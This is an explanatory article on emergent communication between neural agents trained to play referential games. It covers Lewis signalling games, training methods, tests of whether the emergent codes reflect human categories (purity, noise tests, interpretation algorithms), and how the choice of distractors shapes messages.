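# Emergent Communication in Referential Games and Whether It Yields Task-Oriented Language

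## How a referential game works and how agents learn to play it

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. One player knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message about it, and the other must use the message to pick out the target. Philosophers and game theorists have used such games for decades to study how signals acquire meaning. Since about 2017, artificial intelligence researchers have trained neural networks to play them, in work called emergent communication. The networks start without a common language and are rewarded only for correct choices, so they have to develop their own code. It is less clear whether this code is useful only in the game or shares some properties of human language, such as words for kinds of things.

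*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) illustrates one round with the first of these games to use photographs. The computer selects two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and marks the car as the target. One network, the sender, receives both photographs and the mark, and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The other network, the receiver, gets that symbol and the same two photographs in random order, without the mark, and chooses one. If it chooses the car, both networks receive a reward of 1; otherwise both receive 0. The training program then adjusts their weights slightly, and a new round begins with new photographs.

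The pictures other than the target are the distractors, and the list of symbols is the vocabulary. A message is a single symbol or, in most later games, a string of symbols up to some maximum length. The symbols have no meaning or rules of use before play starts. The emergent code is the mapping between inputs and messages that the agents develop. Because the reward is shared, neither agent can gain by misleading the other. Many authors call the sender and receiver the "speaker" and "listener". Agents described as trained from scratch know no language before the game, though the part that processes images may have had earlier training.

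### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the underlying game in his 1969 book *Convention* to answer a puzzle raised by W. V. Quine: if words get their meaning by convention, and conventions come from agreement, people would have needed a language in which to agree. As reconstructed in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007), Lewis's reply was that a convention can be the stable outcome of repeated interaction and need not come from agreement.

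In the simplest version there are *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts, and exactly one act is right for each state. A state is drawn at random. The sender observes it and sends a signal, and the receiver observes the signal but not the state and picks an act. Both score 1 if the act is right for the state and 0 otherwise. In a referential game, the state is the identity of the target and the act is the receiver's choice. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal. With two equally likely states, each player has four strategies, so there are sixteen combinations. Two of these succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time.

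Lewis called a combination of sender and receiver strategies that always succeeds a signalling system. Huttegger proves that signalling systems are exactly the strict Nash equilibria of the game, meaning that either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. Any one-to-one pairing of signals with states works if the receiver uses the same pairing in reverse, so there are *n*! signalling systems, which gives 2 for two states, 6 for three and 40,320 for eight.

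Agents can also settle into worse equilibria. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver always performs the same act. The players do no better than chance, yet neither can improve by changing strategy alone, because the signal carries no information and the receiver ignores it. With three or more states there is also partial pooling, in which the signals distinguish some states but not others. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) gives an example with three states. The sender has two interchangeable signals for state A and only one signal for both B and C. The receiver is always right about A but has to guess between B and C, so the pair succeeds two times in three.

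Barrett also measured how often simple learners end up in this situation. In his simulations, the sender had one urn per state, filled with balls that stood for signals, and the receiver had one urn per signal, filled with balls that stood for acts. The players drew at random, and after a success each added another ball of the kind it had just drawn. With two states, the players always approached a signalling system. After a million rounds, 9.6% of runs with three states had failed to do so, as had 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight, though even the failed runs did better than chance. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès later proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that, for any number of states and signals, this learning rule can settle permanently on codes with synonyms (several signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states).

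Agents learn more reliably when they have spare signals. When Barrett gave three-state players a fourth signal, the failure rate fell from 12% to 1.5% in 200 runs, and with a fifth there were no failures, though the extra signals brought redundancy. Neural networks behave similarly. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that their agents needed far more possible messages than there were inputs to describe. Even in the settings they kept for analysis, only about 25 of 48 training runs on average reached 99% accuracy. Some features of an emergent code, such as synonyms, may therefore reflect how the agents learned rather than what the game requires. Because one training run is weak evidence about what a game produces, researchers repeat runs from different random starting points, or seeds.

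The reward contains no information about which symbol should mean what. If two agents use symbol 17 for dogs and symbol 4 for cars, swapping the two symbols in both agents leaves the outcome of every round unchanged. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games*, this is why Lewis introduced these games as a model in which the meaning of signals is "purely conventional". The reward also doesn't favour one kind of meaning over another. A code that names the animal earns the same as a code that reports which picture is brighter, provided that both identify the target equally often.

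### Learning from reward

Neural networks have weights instead of urns. The method that most researchers in this area have used to adjust those weights by reward is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For the sender, one round has four steps:

1. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each symbol $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
2. It draws a symbol $m$ at random according to those probabilities.
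3. The receiver makes its choice, and a reward $r$ comes back.
4. The training program changes the sender's weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the sender's input and $\alpha$ is the step size. Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid x)$ makes the symbol just sent, $m$, more probable given $x$. The reward scales the update, so a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

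In an example with two images and two symbols, A and B, all scores start at 0, so the sender picks each symbol with probability 0.50. The sender happens to send A for image 1, the target, and the receiver guesses correctly. With a step size of 1, the rule raises the score of A by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and lowers that of B by the same amount. The new probability of A for image 1 is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.73. A second success with A would raise it to about 0.82, and the steps keep shrinking as the choice becomes more certain.

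If the receiver learns by the same rule, it now reads A as image 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose that image 2 is the next target. The sender has learned nothing about image 2 and still picks A or B with equal probability, but A now leads to a correct choice only 27% of the time, against 50% for B. The pair will therefore succeed with B in 25% of such rounds and with A in only 13%. One lucky guess has tilted the game towards one of its two signalling systems. (In this toy case each image has its own scores. In a real network all images share the same weights, so an update for one dog also shifts the symbols for similar pictures, and this is what makes generalisation to unseen images possible at all.)

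The updates are noisy because each one uses a single sampled message and is right only on average. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, cite this high variance as a reason training can be difficult. The usual remedy is to replace $r$ with $r - b$, where the baseline $b$ is a running mean of past results. With $b = 0.5$ in the example above, a success moves the probability of A to 0.62 and a failure moves it to 0.38, so the sender learns from failures too. Subtracting the same number whichever symbol the sender drew doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients cancel.

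A second addition is the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. It discourages a sender from committing to a few symbols before it has tried the others. This matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning because both agents learn at once and each is part of the other's environment, so a symbol that failed earlier in training may work later.

### The hybrid method and Gumbel-softmax

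Only the sender needs REINFORCE. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through every calculation that led to it, but the error can't be traced back through the sender's random draw of a symbol. The receiver can still learn by backpropagation because its output is a smooth function of the message and the training program has the right answer. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software toolkit for these games, therefore supports a hybrid that trains the receiver with backpropagation and the sender with REINFORCE. Chaabouni and colleagues compared the available methods in preliminary experiments and found that the hybrid converged fastest and most stably. *Anaphoric Structure Emerges Between Neural Networks* (2023) still describes the same arrangement.

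In the hybrid, the sender's reward is usually the receiver's error with the sign reversed. The error shrinks as the receiver gives the target a higher probability. The standard (cross-entropy) error is 0.92 at a probability of 0.4 and 0.11 at 0.9. The sender therefore learns from near misses as well as from wins. The receiver gets the correct answer after each round, not just whether its choice was right, so the common description of these agents as learning from game success alone is a little loose.

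The main alternative to REINFORCE dispenses with trial and error. Havrylov and Titov brought into these games a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, had described shortly before. During training, the sender transmits a blend of symbols in place of a single one, with weights

$$y_k = \frac{(p_k \, e^{g_k})^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j (p_j \, e^{g_j})^{1/\tau}}$$

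where the $g_k$ are random numbers from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose that two symbols are equally probable and the random numbers come out as 1.0 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1 the blend is 69% of the first symbol and 31% of the second; at 0.1 it is 99.97% of the first, in effect a discrete choice. Because the blend varies smoothly with the sender's probabilities, the receiver's error can flow back through the message into the sender.

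Both REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax give the sender feedback on how well its message worked, but Gumbel-softmax, which is not reinforcement learning, also provides a gradient showing how to change the blend of symbols to reduce the error. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous link like this turns two agents into a single large network, and that a discrete channel makes a simulation "genuinely 'multi-agent'". Gumbel-softmax falls between the two because it uses the continuous link only in training. With either method, the symbols are still interchangeable at the start, as in Lewis's game.

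### Variants of the game

Referential games differ in whether the receiver sees candidates and in how many it sees, and both affect how much a message must convey. In a discrimination game, the receiver chooses the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, it sees no candidates and must rebuild the target, or its description, from the message alone. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, point out that reconstruction amounts to discrimination among all possible inputs. Telling two pictures apart takes one bit, so a vocabulary of two symbols can be enough. Chaabouni and colleagues had their receiver recover one of 1,000 inputs, which takes about ten bits if the inputs are equally likely, and every input needs its own message. Discrimination games with more distractors fall between these extremes; Havrylov and Titov used 127.

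Referential games also differ in what the sender sees. In the game with the dog and the car, the sender sees both the target and the distractor, so it can send a message that means something like "the darker one", which describes the target only relative to that distractor. In Havrylov and Titov's game, the sender sees only the target. It can't base its message on a contrast with the distractors, which favors messages that describe the target itself. Results from one kind of game may therefore not hold for the other.

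### "Task-oriented" and "human-like"

Authors use "task-oriented" in two senses. In the broader sense, a code is task-oriented if its distinctions and form follow from what the game rewards, so it separates the things the receiver must tell apart and may ignore the rest. The narrower sense adds a comparison with human language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) look for codes that convey what the task needs more concisely than natural language does and, separately, for codes that outsiders cannot read. A code can fit one sense but not the other. Its messages may be needlessly long and still make exactly the distinctions the game rewards. Conversely, the models in Carmeli and colleagues' study already know human language and are not trained on the game; they invent concise codes largely because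 their instructions ask for them.

"Human-like" is vaguer still, and the term is of use only when it names a property that a researcher can test. Five such properties recur in this literature:

- Words for categories. "Dog" applies to any dog, in any picture, next to any distractor.
- Compositionality, or building a message from parts that each keep their own meaning, as in "red triangle". Success with such messages does not show that the receiver reads them part by part. In standard signalling models, according to Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, a receiver that loses the information in one part of a message loses the information in the other parts as well.
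- Short forms for common meanings. In human languages frequent words tend to be shorter than rare ones, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation.
- Conventions shared across a community, so that an agent uses the same code with every partner and in both roles. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that failed this test: in a game about matching tools to fruit, the same agents used different codes depending on which of the two they had to describe.
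- Intelligibility to people who took no part in the training.

Agents can earn the reward in a basic referential game without any of these. A task-oriented language can still be human-like, however. Human languages are also shaped by use, and Lazaridou and Baroni call the agents' habit of making only the distinctions they need "too human", since people save effort in the same way.

### When success shows that the messages matter

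In a referential game, a receiver that scores above chance must be using the messages, because nothing else indicates which candidate is the target. If it ignored them, it could only guess, and with ten equally likely candidates it would be right one time in ten. Lazaridou and Baroni write that "task success trivially depends on establishing a communication code".

The argument depends on using the correct chance level. In one of Barrett's three-state games, one state came up 80% of the time, and 37 of 100 runs ended with a success rate of about 0.8, which a receiver would get by always choosing the act for the common state. Chaabouni and colleagues, whose training inputs are also very unequal in frequency, avoid this problem by testing each input once. Even a sound score is evidence only that the messages work, not of what they mean.

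When agents also move about, collect things or otherwise act on their surroundings, their scores may rise for reasons unrelated to communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where another agent's behaviour changes with the message it receives. One might expect positive signalling to arise only where there is positive listening, since an agent has little reason to send messages that others ignore.

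Lowe and colleagues found a counterexample in a game where two agents exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. A payoff table that both agents could see set the rewards, and it changed every round. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, with mutual information of 0.20 for tables with two actions per player, 0.51 for four and 0.54 for eight. The researchers then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, which made communication impossible. The mutual information changed little (0.20, 0.49 and 0.60). The correlation arose because each agent's network computed actions and messages from shared layers, and it nearly vanished when actions and messages had separate networks.

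To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose changing the message while holding everything else fixed, then checking whether the other agent's action changes. In their ordinary, unscrambled games, the message's effect was at or near its minimum in 89% of games with the smallest tables and 99.9% of games with the largest. They advise against the cruder test of blanking out the messages after training, since a network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the messages held nothing useful.

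Some later work defines these terms differently. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it, which Lowe and colleagues' definition would exclude. This matters little in referential games, because the receiver's only action is its choice, and a message that never affects that choice cannot raise the score above chance.

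## A game with photographs, and the same agents tested on random noise

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used the dog-and-car game to test whether two networks could learn to win it and whether the symbols would come to mean anything people would recognise.

The researchers' pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and apple, which an earlier study had sorted into 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. For each round, the program drew two concepts at random, picked one photograph of each and made one the target.

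The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers produced by VGG, an image network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In some runs the list held VGG's probabilities for 1,000 object classes, and in others it held 4,096 numbers from an earlier layer. Either way, the input already reflected what kind of object the photograph showed before the agents had exchanged any symbols.

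The sender transmitted one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver scored both photographs by how well they matched the symbol, then chose one at random, with the better match more likely to be chosen. Both agents learned with REINFORCE over 50,000 training iterations in batches of 32.

### Two designs for the sender

The researchers tried two kinds of sender, called agnostic and informed. Both receive the target's numbers first and the distractor's second, so the order identifies the photograph to describe. Both then compress each photograph to 50 numbers.

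The agnostic sender puts the two sets of 50 numbers side by side and computes a score for every symbol from all 100 at once. Nothing in its design links the target's seventh number to the distractor's seventh, although both measure the same feature. It can learn to compare the photographs feature by feature, but only by trial and error. The informed sender is built to make that comparison. Each of its 20 small filters combines the target's value and the distractor's value for one feature at a time, and a second stage turns the results into scores for the symbols.

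Both designs won 99% or 100% of test rounds in every configuration, but they differed in how many symbols they used. The agnostic sender used two, even when it had 100 available. The informed sender used all 10 symbols of the small vocabulary and 38 or 58 of the large one, depending on which layer of the image network supplied its input.

Two symbols can be enough to tell two pictures apart, and once a pair of agents wins nearly every round with two, a third would add little to their reward. It is less clear why the informed sender kept using dozens, and Lazaridou and colleagues did not test for the cause. Perhaps the agnostic sender finds one contrast that works and stops there, while the informed sender can make many feature-by-feature comparisons, each of which can drive its own symbol. The researchers did check that the extra symbols were not just synonyms, by tabulating how often the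 sender used each symbol for each pair of photographs. If the symbols had been interchangeable, one or two underlying patterns would have accounted for most of the table, but about 50 were needed.

The success rates also imply that some senders chose symbols based on the distractor as well as the target. If each symbol stood for a fixed kind of picture, as "dog" does, then with only two symbols, both photographs would call for the same symbol in at least about half of all rounds. The receiver would have to guess in those rounds, so the agents could win at most about 75% of the time. In general, agents with *k* such symbols can win at most about 1 − 1/(2*k*) of rounds, which is 95% for ten symbols. The agnostic senders won 99% with two symbols and the informed senders won 100% with ten, both above these limits. For the sender with 58 symbols, the limit is about 99%, too close to its actual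 score to show whether its choices depended on the distractor.

### Purity

To see whether the symbols followed human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues measured their purity. They grouped the concepts by symbol, assigning each concept to the symbol the sender used most often when that concept was the target. Purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. For example, if one group has six mammals among its ten concepts and another has seven vehicles among its ten, purity is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

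Some groups will look orderly by luck, especially if there are many small ones, so the researchers compared each result with the purity they got after randomly shuffling the symbols among the concepts. The best configuration, the informed sender using 58 symbols, reached 46%, 27 points above chance. The other informed senders scored between 32% and 41%, and the agnostic senders scored between 19% and 21%, or 15 points above chance. Every score was significantly better than chance but far below the 100% that a code following the categories perfectly would reach.

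However, purity is not a fair way to compare the two designs. The agnostic sender's purity is low partly because it used only two symbols. Two symbols make only two groups, so at most two of the 20 categories can be the most common in a group, and every concept from the other 18 lowers its purity. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. Fixed labels of that sort could not have won 99% of rounds, so the symbols may have meant something closer to "the more animal-like of the two".

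### Different photographs of the same things

When both agents receive the same two photographs, they can base their signals on any detail in them, such as overall brightness. To prevent this, the researchers changed the game so that the agents saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents then had to rely on what photographs of a concept tend to have in common.

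The agents still won most rounds, and Lazaridou and colleagues report a small rise in purity, which mostly disappears after correcting for chance. The table compares the two games for senders that received the 4,096-number input.

| Sender and vocabulary | Game | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | Same photographs | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
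| Informed, 100 | Different photographs | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Informed, 10 | Same photographs | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Informed, 10 | Different photographs | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | Same photographs | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 100 | Different photographs | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | Same photographs | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 10 | Different photographs | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

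Raw purity rose in all four configurations, but the margin over chance rose in only one. The different photographs therefore seem to have done little to bring the symbols closer to human categories.

### Adding labels and asking people to play

A symbol that matches a category perfectly is still no use to a person who doesn't know which category it is. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore had the informed sender play the game in half of its training trials and learn to name photographs in the other half, using 100 of the concept names as labels. Both tasks used the same layer to compress the image, and each of the 100 symbols corresponded to one of these names.

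With the labelling, the agents still learned to win every round. The sender now used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, 37 points above chance. In 632 test pairs the target belonged to one of the labelled concepts, and in 47% of them the sender used exactly the right name (chance would give 1%). In the other 53% it used a different symbol, even though it had been learning the object's name. The game does not penalize a wrong name as long as the receiver understands it.

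The researchers then replaced the receiver with people. They trained the agents in the same way, but took the pictures from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people had described particular regions. Most of the new pictures showed things the sender had no name for. The human descriptions contained any of the sender's 100 words in only 25 of the 298 test pairs. For each pair, ten people saw the two pictures and the sender's word and picked the picture that seemed more closely related to it. They were right 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sender's word for a stretch of sea was "dolphin", and all ten people chose correctly. Its word for a patch of land was "fence", and eight of the ten chose correctly.

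This shows that a code can become partly intelligible to outsiders and still be useful in the game. But the intelligibility came from the human labels rather than the game. Later researchers took the idea much further by starting with models already trained on a human language.

### One hundred runs of each game

Purity describes which symbols the sender chose, but not what the agents had picked up from the photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the receiver and the informed sender with a vocabulary of 100 symbols to examine what the agents had picked up directly, in *How agents see things*. They ran each game with 100 seeds and counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80% of validation rounds.

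When both agents saw the same photographs, 96 of the 100 runs succeeded, but only 19 did when they saw different ones, a setup that was supposed to encourage more general meanings. Even the best run with different photographs won just 83% of test rounds, while Lazaridou and colleagues had reported 100% for the informed sender. Some of that gap may come from the test pictures, since Bouchacourt and Baroni used new photographs, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues drew their test rounds by the same method as their training rounds. The 2016 results also include only one success rate per configuration, so they don't show how often training failed.

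Bouchacourt and Baroni then compared how the sender, the receiver and the image network each represented the same photographs. Their numbers are not directly comparable, because the input has 4,096 numbers per photograph and the agents' versions have far fewer. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, gets round this problem in three steps:

1. For one network, compute how similar its representations are for every possible pair of photographs.
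2. Do the same for the other network, with the photographs in the same order.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities. A score of 1 means that both networks rank the pairs identically from most to least similar, and a score near 0 means that the rankings have nothing to do with each other.

In successful runs of the same-photograph game, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other, so they represented the photographs in nearly the same way. Each scored only 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, the agents matched each other poorly (0.39) but stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Agents thus learned to communicate by moving their representations away from the image network's and towards each other's. The successful runs of the different-photograph game showed the same pattern, with a score of 0.90 between the agents and scores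 of 0.40 and 0.37 with the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that photographs of the same concept became less similar, relative to other pairs, in the sender's representation. In the input, their average similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs, but in the sender's representation it was only 0.57 above. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the shift. Because the agents never have to tell one dog from another, they might have come to treat all dogs alike, much as people do when they sort things into categories, but then photographs of the same concept should have become more similar.

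### The noise test

If the agents were ignoring the objects in the photographs, removing the objects should make little difference. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this by replacing the image vectors with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without training the agents further. The table gives the share of rounds won by the best run of each game. Guessing would win 50%.

| Agents trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
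|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained only on photographs could pick out one of two noise patterns 95% of the time, or 87% if they had trained on different photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents' representations are "not capturing conceptual properties at all" and that the agents compare low-level properties of the two inputs.

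In a second test, meant to show that the code is relative, they gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, once with each vector as the target. In over 99% of pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the target was swapped. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sender with fixed names would also change its symbol, from "dog" to "car" when the target changed from the dog to the car. Any sender that wins has to do this, because the receiver sees the same two candidates each time and can identify the target only from the symbol. A more informative test would keep the target and change the distractor, since a fixed name should then stay the same. The success of the senders with two and ten symbols is better evidence for a relative code, because fixed names could not have achieved it.

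### From noise back to photographs

The noise test shows that the agents can win without any concepts to refer to. Their symbols could still be related to concepts when they look at photographs, and the above-chance purity suggests that they are to some extent.

Both findings can be true if the agents use a simple relative code. Suppose the sender uses symbol A if the target has more of some visual feature than the distractor, and symbol B if it has less. A concept whose photographs have more of the feature than 80% of other photographs will get symbol A in about 80% of rounds. Purity counts only each concept's most common symbol, so it places this concept in group A with other concepts that have a lot of the feature. If mammals usually have a lot of it, group A will contain many mammals and purity will exceed chance, even though A means "more of the feature" rather than "mammal". The same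 code also works on noise, because one of any two random vectors will have more of the feature than the other.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's own results contain signs of category information. Agents trained on the same photographs won 72% of rounds when they were given different photographs of the same concepts, against 50% expected from guessing. The sender and receiver could then coordinate only on what photographs of one concept tend to share. That may include the background, such as the sea behind a dolphin, so the result does not prove that the agents recognised the objects. Photographs of the same concept also remained more similar than average in the sender's representation, though much less so than in the input. In the different-photograph game, photographs from the same broad category became more similar than they were in the input, at 0.75 standard deviations above the average against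 0.61.

*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) tests the point more directly in a larger experiment. The agents learned to process images from scratch on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 photographs, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In some runs both agents saw the identical target, and in others each saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred version. The sender and receiver either shared one image network or had separate ones. The researchers tested the agents on new photographs and on images made of random pixels, and measured how much the symbols revealed about the ImageNet labels, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a perfect match).

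| Views of the target in training | Image network | Success on new photographs | Success on noise | Match between symbols and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Altered separately | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Altered separately | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

The pair in the second row won 43.4% of rounds on noise, more than 50 times the chance rate, yet its symbols were significantly related to the labels. Agents can therefore succeed on noise and still use symbols that carry category information. The two seem to trade off, though, since the pair that did best on noise had symbols with no detectable link to the labels. When the two views were altered separately, the agents did worse on photographs and no longer succeeded on noise.

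Dessì and colleagues point out that failure on noise is not enough to show that symbols have human-like meanings, so they also compared the symbols with the labels. They retrained the informed sender of Lazaridou and colleagues with 127 distractors instead of one, and with a newer image network. It won only 31.2% of rounds on photographs and was at chance on noise, even without altered views. The informed design therefore does not always lead to success on noise, and the 2018 success may have depended on the game having only two candidates. Dessì and colleagues also used pixel noise, which passed through the image network first, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni fed noise straight to the agents. Agents might fail on pixel noise simply because a network trained on photographs gives much the same output for every noisy image.

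The image network may also be the source of much of the category information in these codes. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, note that agents can win by giving each picture a hash code, a short string computed from its low-level details. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves that codes without consistent meanings can earn full reward in discrimination games. Mihai and Hare compared image networks in a game where the receiver chose among 128 pictures, and found that messages reflected object categories most strongly when the network had already been trained on human labels. A network without such training came close when the sender and receiver saw separately altered versions of the pictures. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication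 Games*, manipulated the image network, for instance so that it represented objects of the same colour as more alike, and found that such biases shaped what the messages conveyed. Purity above chance may therefore come as much from VGG's training on labelled photographs as from the game.

On balance, the symbols in the 2016 game carried some information about categories but did not work as names. In the codes with two and ten symbols, the choice of symbol depended on the distractor, and the agents Bouchacourt and Baroni tested on noise used their symbols successfully even though noise contains nothing to name.

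### Reading the codes

Purity and the noise test assess a code as a whole, but they don't show what any particular message means. More recent methods are designed to interpret individual messages.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, trained agents on top of seven existing image networks. The agents learned by backpropagation, and their messages were lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. All the pairs performed at chance on noise. To interpret one pair's messages, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each message as a combination of a few features out of 1,024. They then found the photographs closest to each feature. For one feature, these showed dogs of several breeds, all black on a white background, including a drawing. Among photographs of scenes,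 the closest to the same feature showed dark things against light surroundings, such as killer whales or people in black clothes. The feature looks like "dog" from the training photographs alone, but it seems to combine the animal with its colouring and background.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate their agents' six-symbol messages about photographs of everyday scenes into English. They trained a translation system on the messages and a separate set of English captions, without telling it which message went with which caption. The translations usually named the main object or theme, but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a mouse. They scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions on a scale of 0 to 100, while translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07.

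A system trained on captions tends to produce plausible captions whatever its input, so comparing its output with the picture itself is more informative. Levy and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Human captions scored 0.29, the best translations 0.19, and translations of untrained agents' messages 0.15. The best translations closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained baseline and human captions. Results for agents trained with different seeds were uncorrelated, even on the same test pictures, which suggests that each run produced its own code.

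Other researchers look for the parts of messages that carry meaning. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes a set of messages, each with a list of the attributes of what it described. The algorithm finds the sequence of symbols and the set of attributes that are most informative about each other, records them as a pair, deletes them from the data and starts again. In a game with coloured shapes, it matched the symbol 32 with "circle" and the sequence 4, 5 with "not yellow". Boldt and Mortensen could check the algorithm only on artificial and human languages, because nobody knows the true vocabulary of an emergent code.

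Boldt and Mortensen applied the algorithm to three versions of the shapes game. When the sender had to indicate a single image, the algorithm found 1,124 pairs, and each meaning had a spread of forms equivalent to about eight equally common synonyms. When the sender had to convey a concept and the receiver saw different examples of it, the algorithm found 351 pairs and about two synonyms per meaning. This fits the idea behind the different-photograph game, that agents that share less visual detail develop more regular codes, though Boldt and Mortensen caution that they have too few codes to identify trends.

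*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents the most recent of these methods. Its algorithm groups messages by one property of the picture, such as having two filled shapes. It then looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, and discards those that have the same symbol in all groups, since they don't distinguish the groups. The result is a list of rules that link symbols in certain positions to properties.

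The researchers tried it on agents that described drawings of two shapes, such as a filled circle above and to the left of a cross. One set of senders wrote messages in which seven of the ten symbols never changed and the other three followed rules. For instance, if both shapes were filled but different, all three were the symbol 10. No rule involved where one shape was relative to the other, so these senders apparently never reported it. That may help explain why the receivers chose correctly only 24% of the time.

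The algorithm gave its clearest results for agents that played badly, and it was less helpful with photographs, where the agents succeeded in 94% to 95% of rounds. The researchers cropped pictures of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas from a large annotated collection. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender, but for one sender that the researchers describe in detail, each rule linked a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". The messages had no reusable parts, and pictures with similar attributes did not get similar messages.

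It also requires people to list the relevant properties in advance, and it misses any regularity that has exceptions within a group. The rules connect each message only to properties of the target, which suits a game where the sender sees nothing else. This limit matters for the agents of 2016, because a symbol could mean "the one with more of this feature". Its use would then depend on the distractor too, and no list of the target's properties would reveal its meaning.

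## How the choice of distractors changes what the agents say

If a code follows from its task, it should change when the task does. One way to test this is to change only the distractors, keeping the agents and their training the same. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) ran this test with both lists of attributes and raw images in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*. The sender saw only the target, so it could adapt its messages to the kind of distractor that usually came up, but not to the candidates in a particular round.

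### When a colour word is enough

Suppose the target is a red circle and the distractors are a blue circle and a green square. The word "red" identifies the target, while "circle" leaves two candidates. If the experimenter always picks distractors of a different colour from the target, a sender with one word per colour wins every round. A word for shape would not increase the reward, so training does not push the sender to develop one.

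With random distractors, a colour word sometimes fails, because another candidate has the same colour and the receiver has to guess. If there are $v$ equally common colours and $d$ distractors, a pair that communicates only colour wins this share of rounds:

$$\frac{v}{d+1}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{v}\right)^{d+1}\right]$$

The table gives the results for objects with eight possible colours and five possible shapes.

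| Distractors | Message gives colour | Message gives shape | Message gives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, always a different colour | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One, random | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| One, always the same colour | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Nineteen, random | 37% | 25% | 79% |

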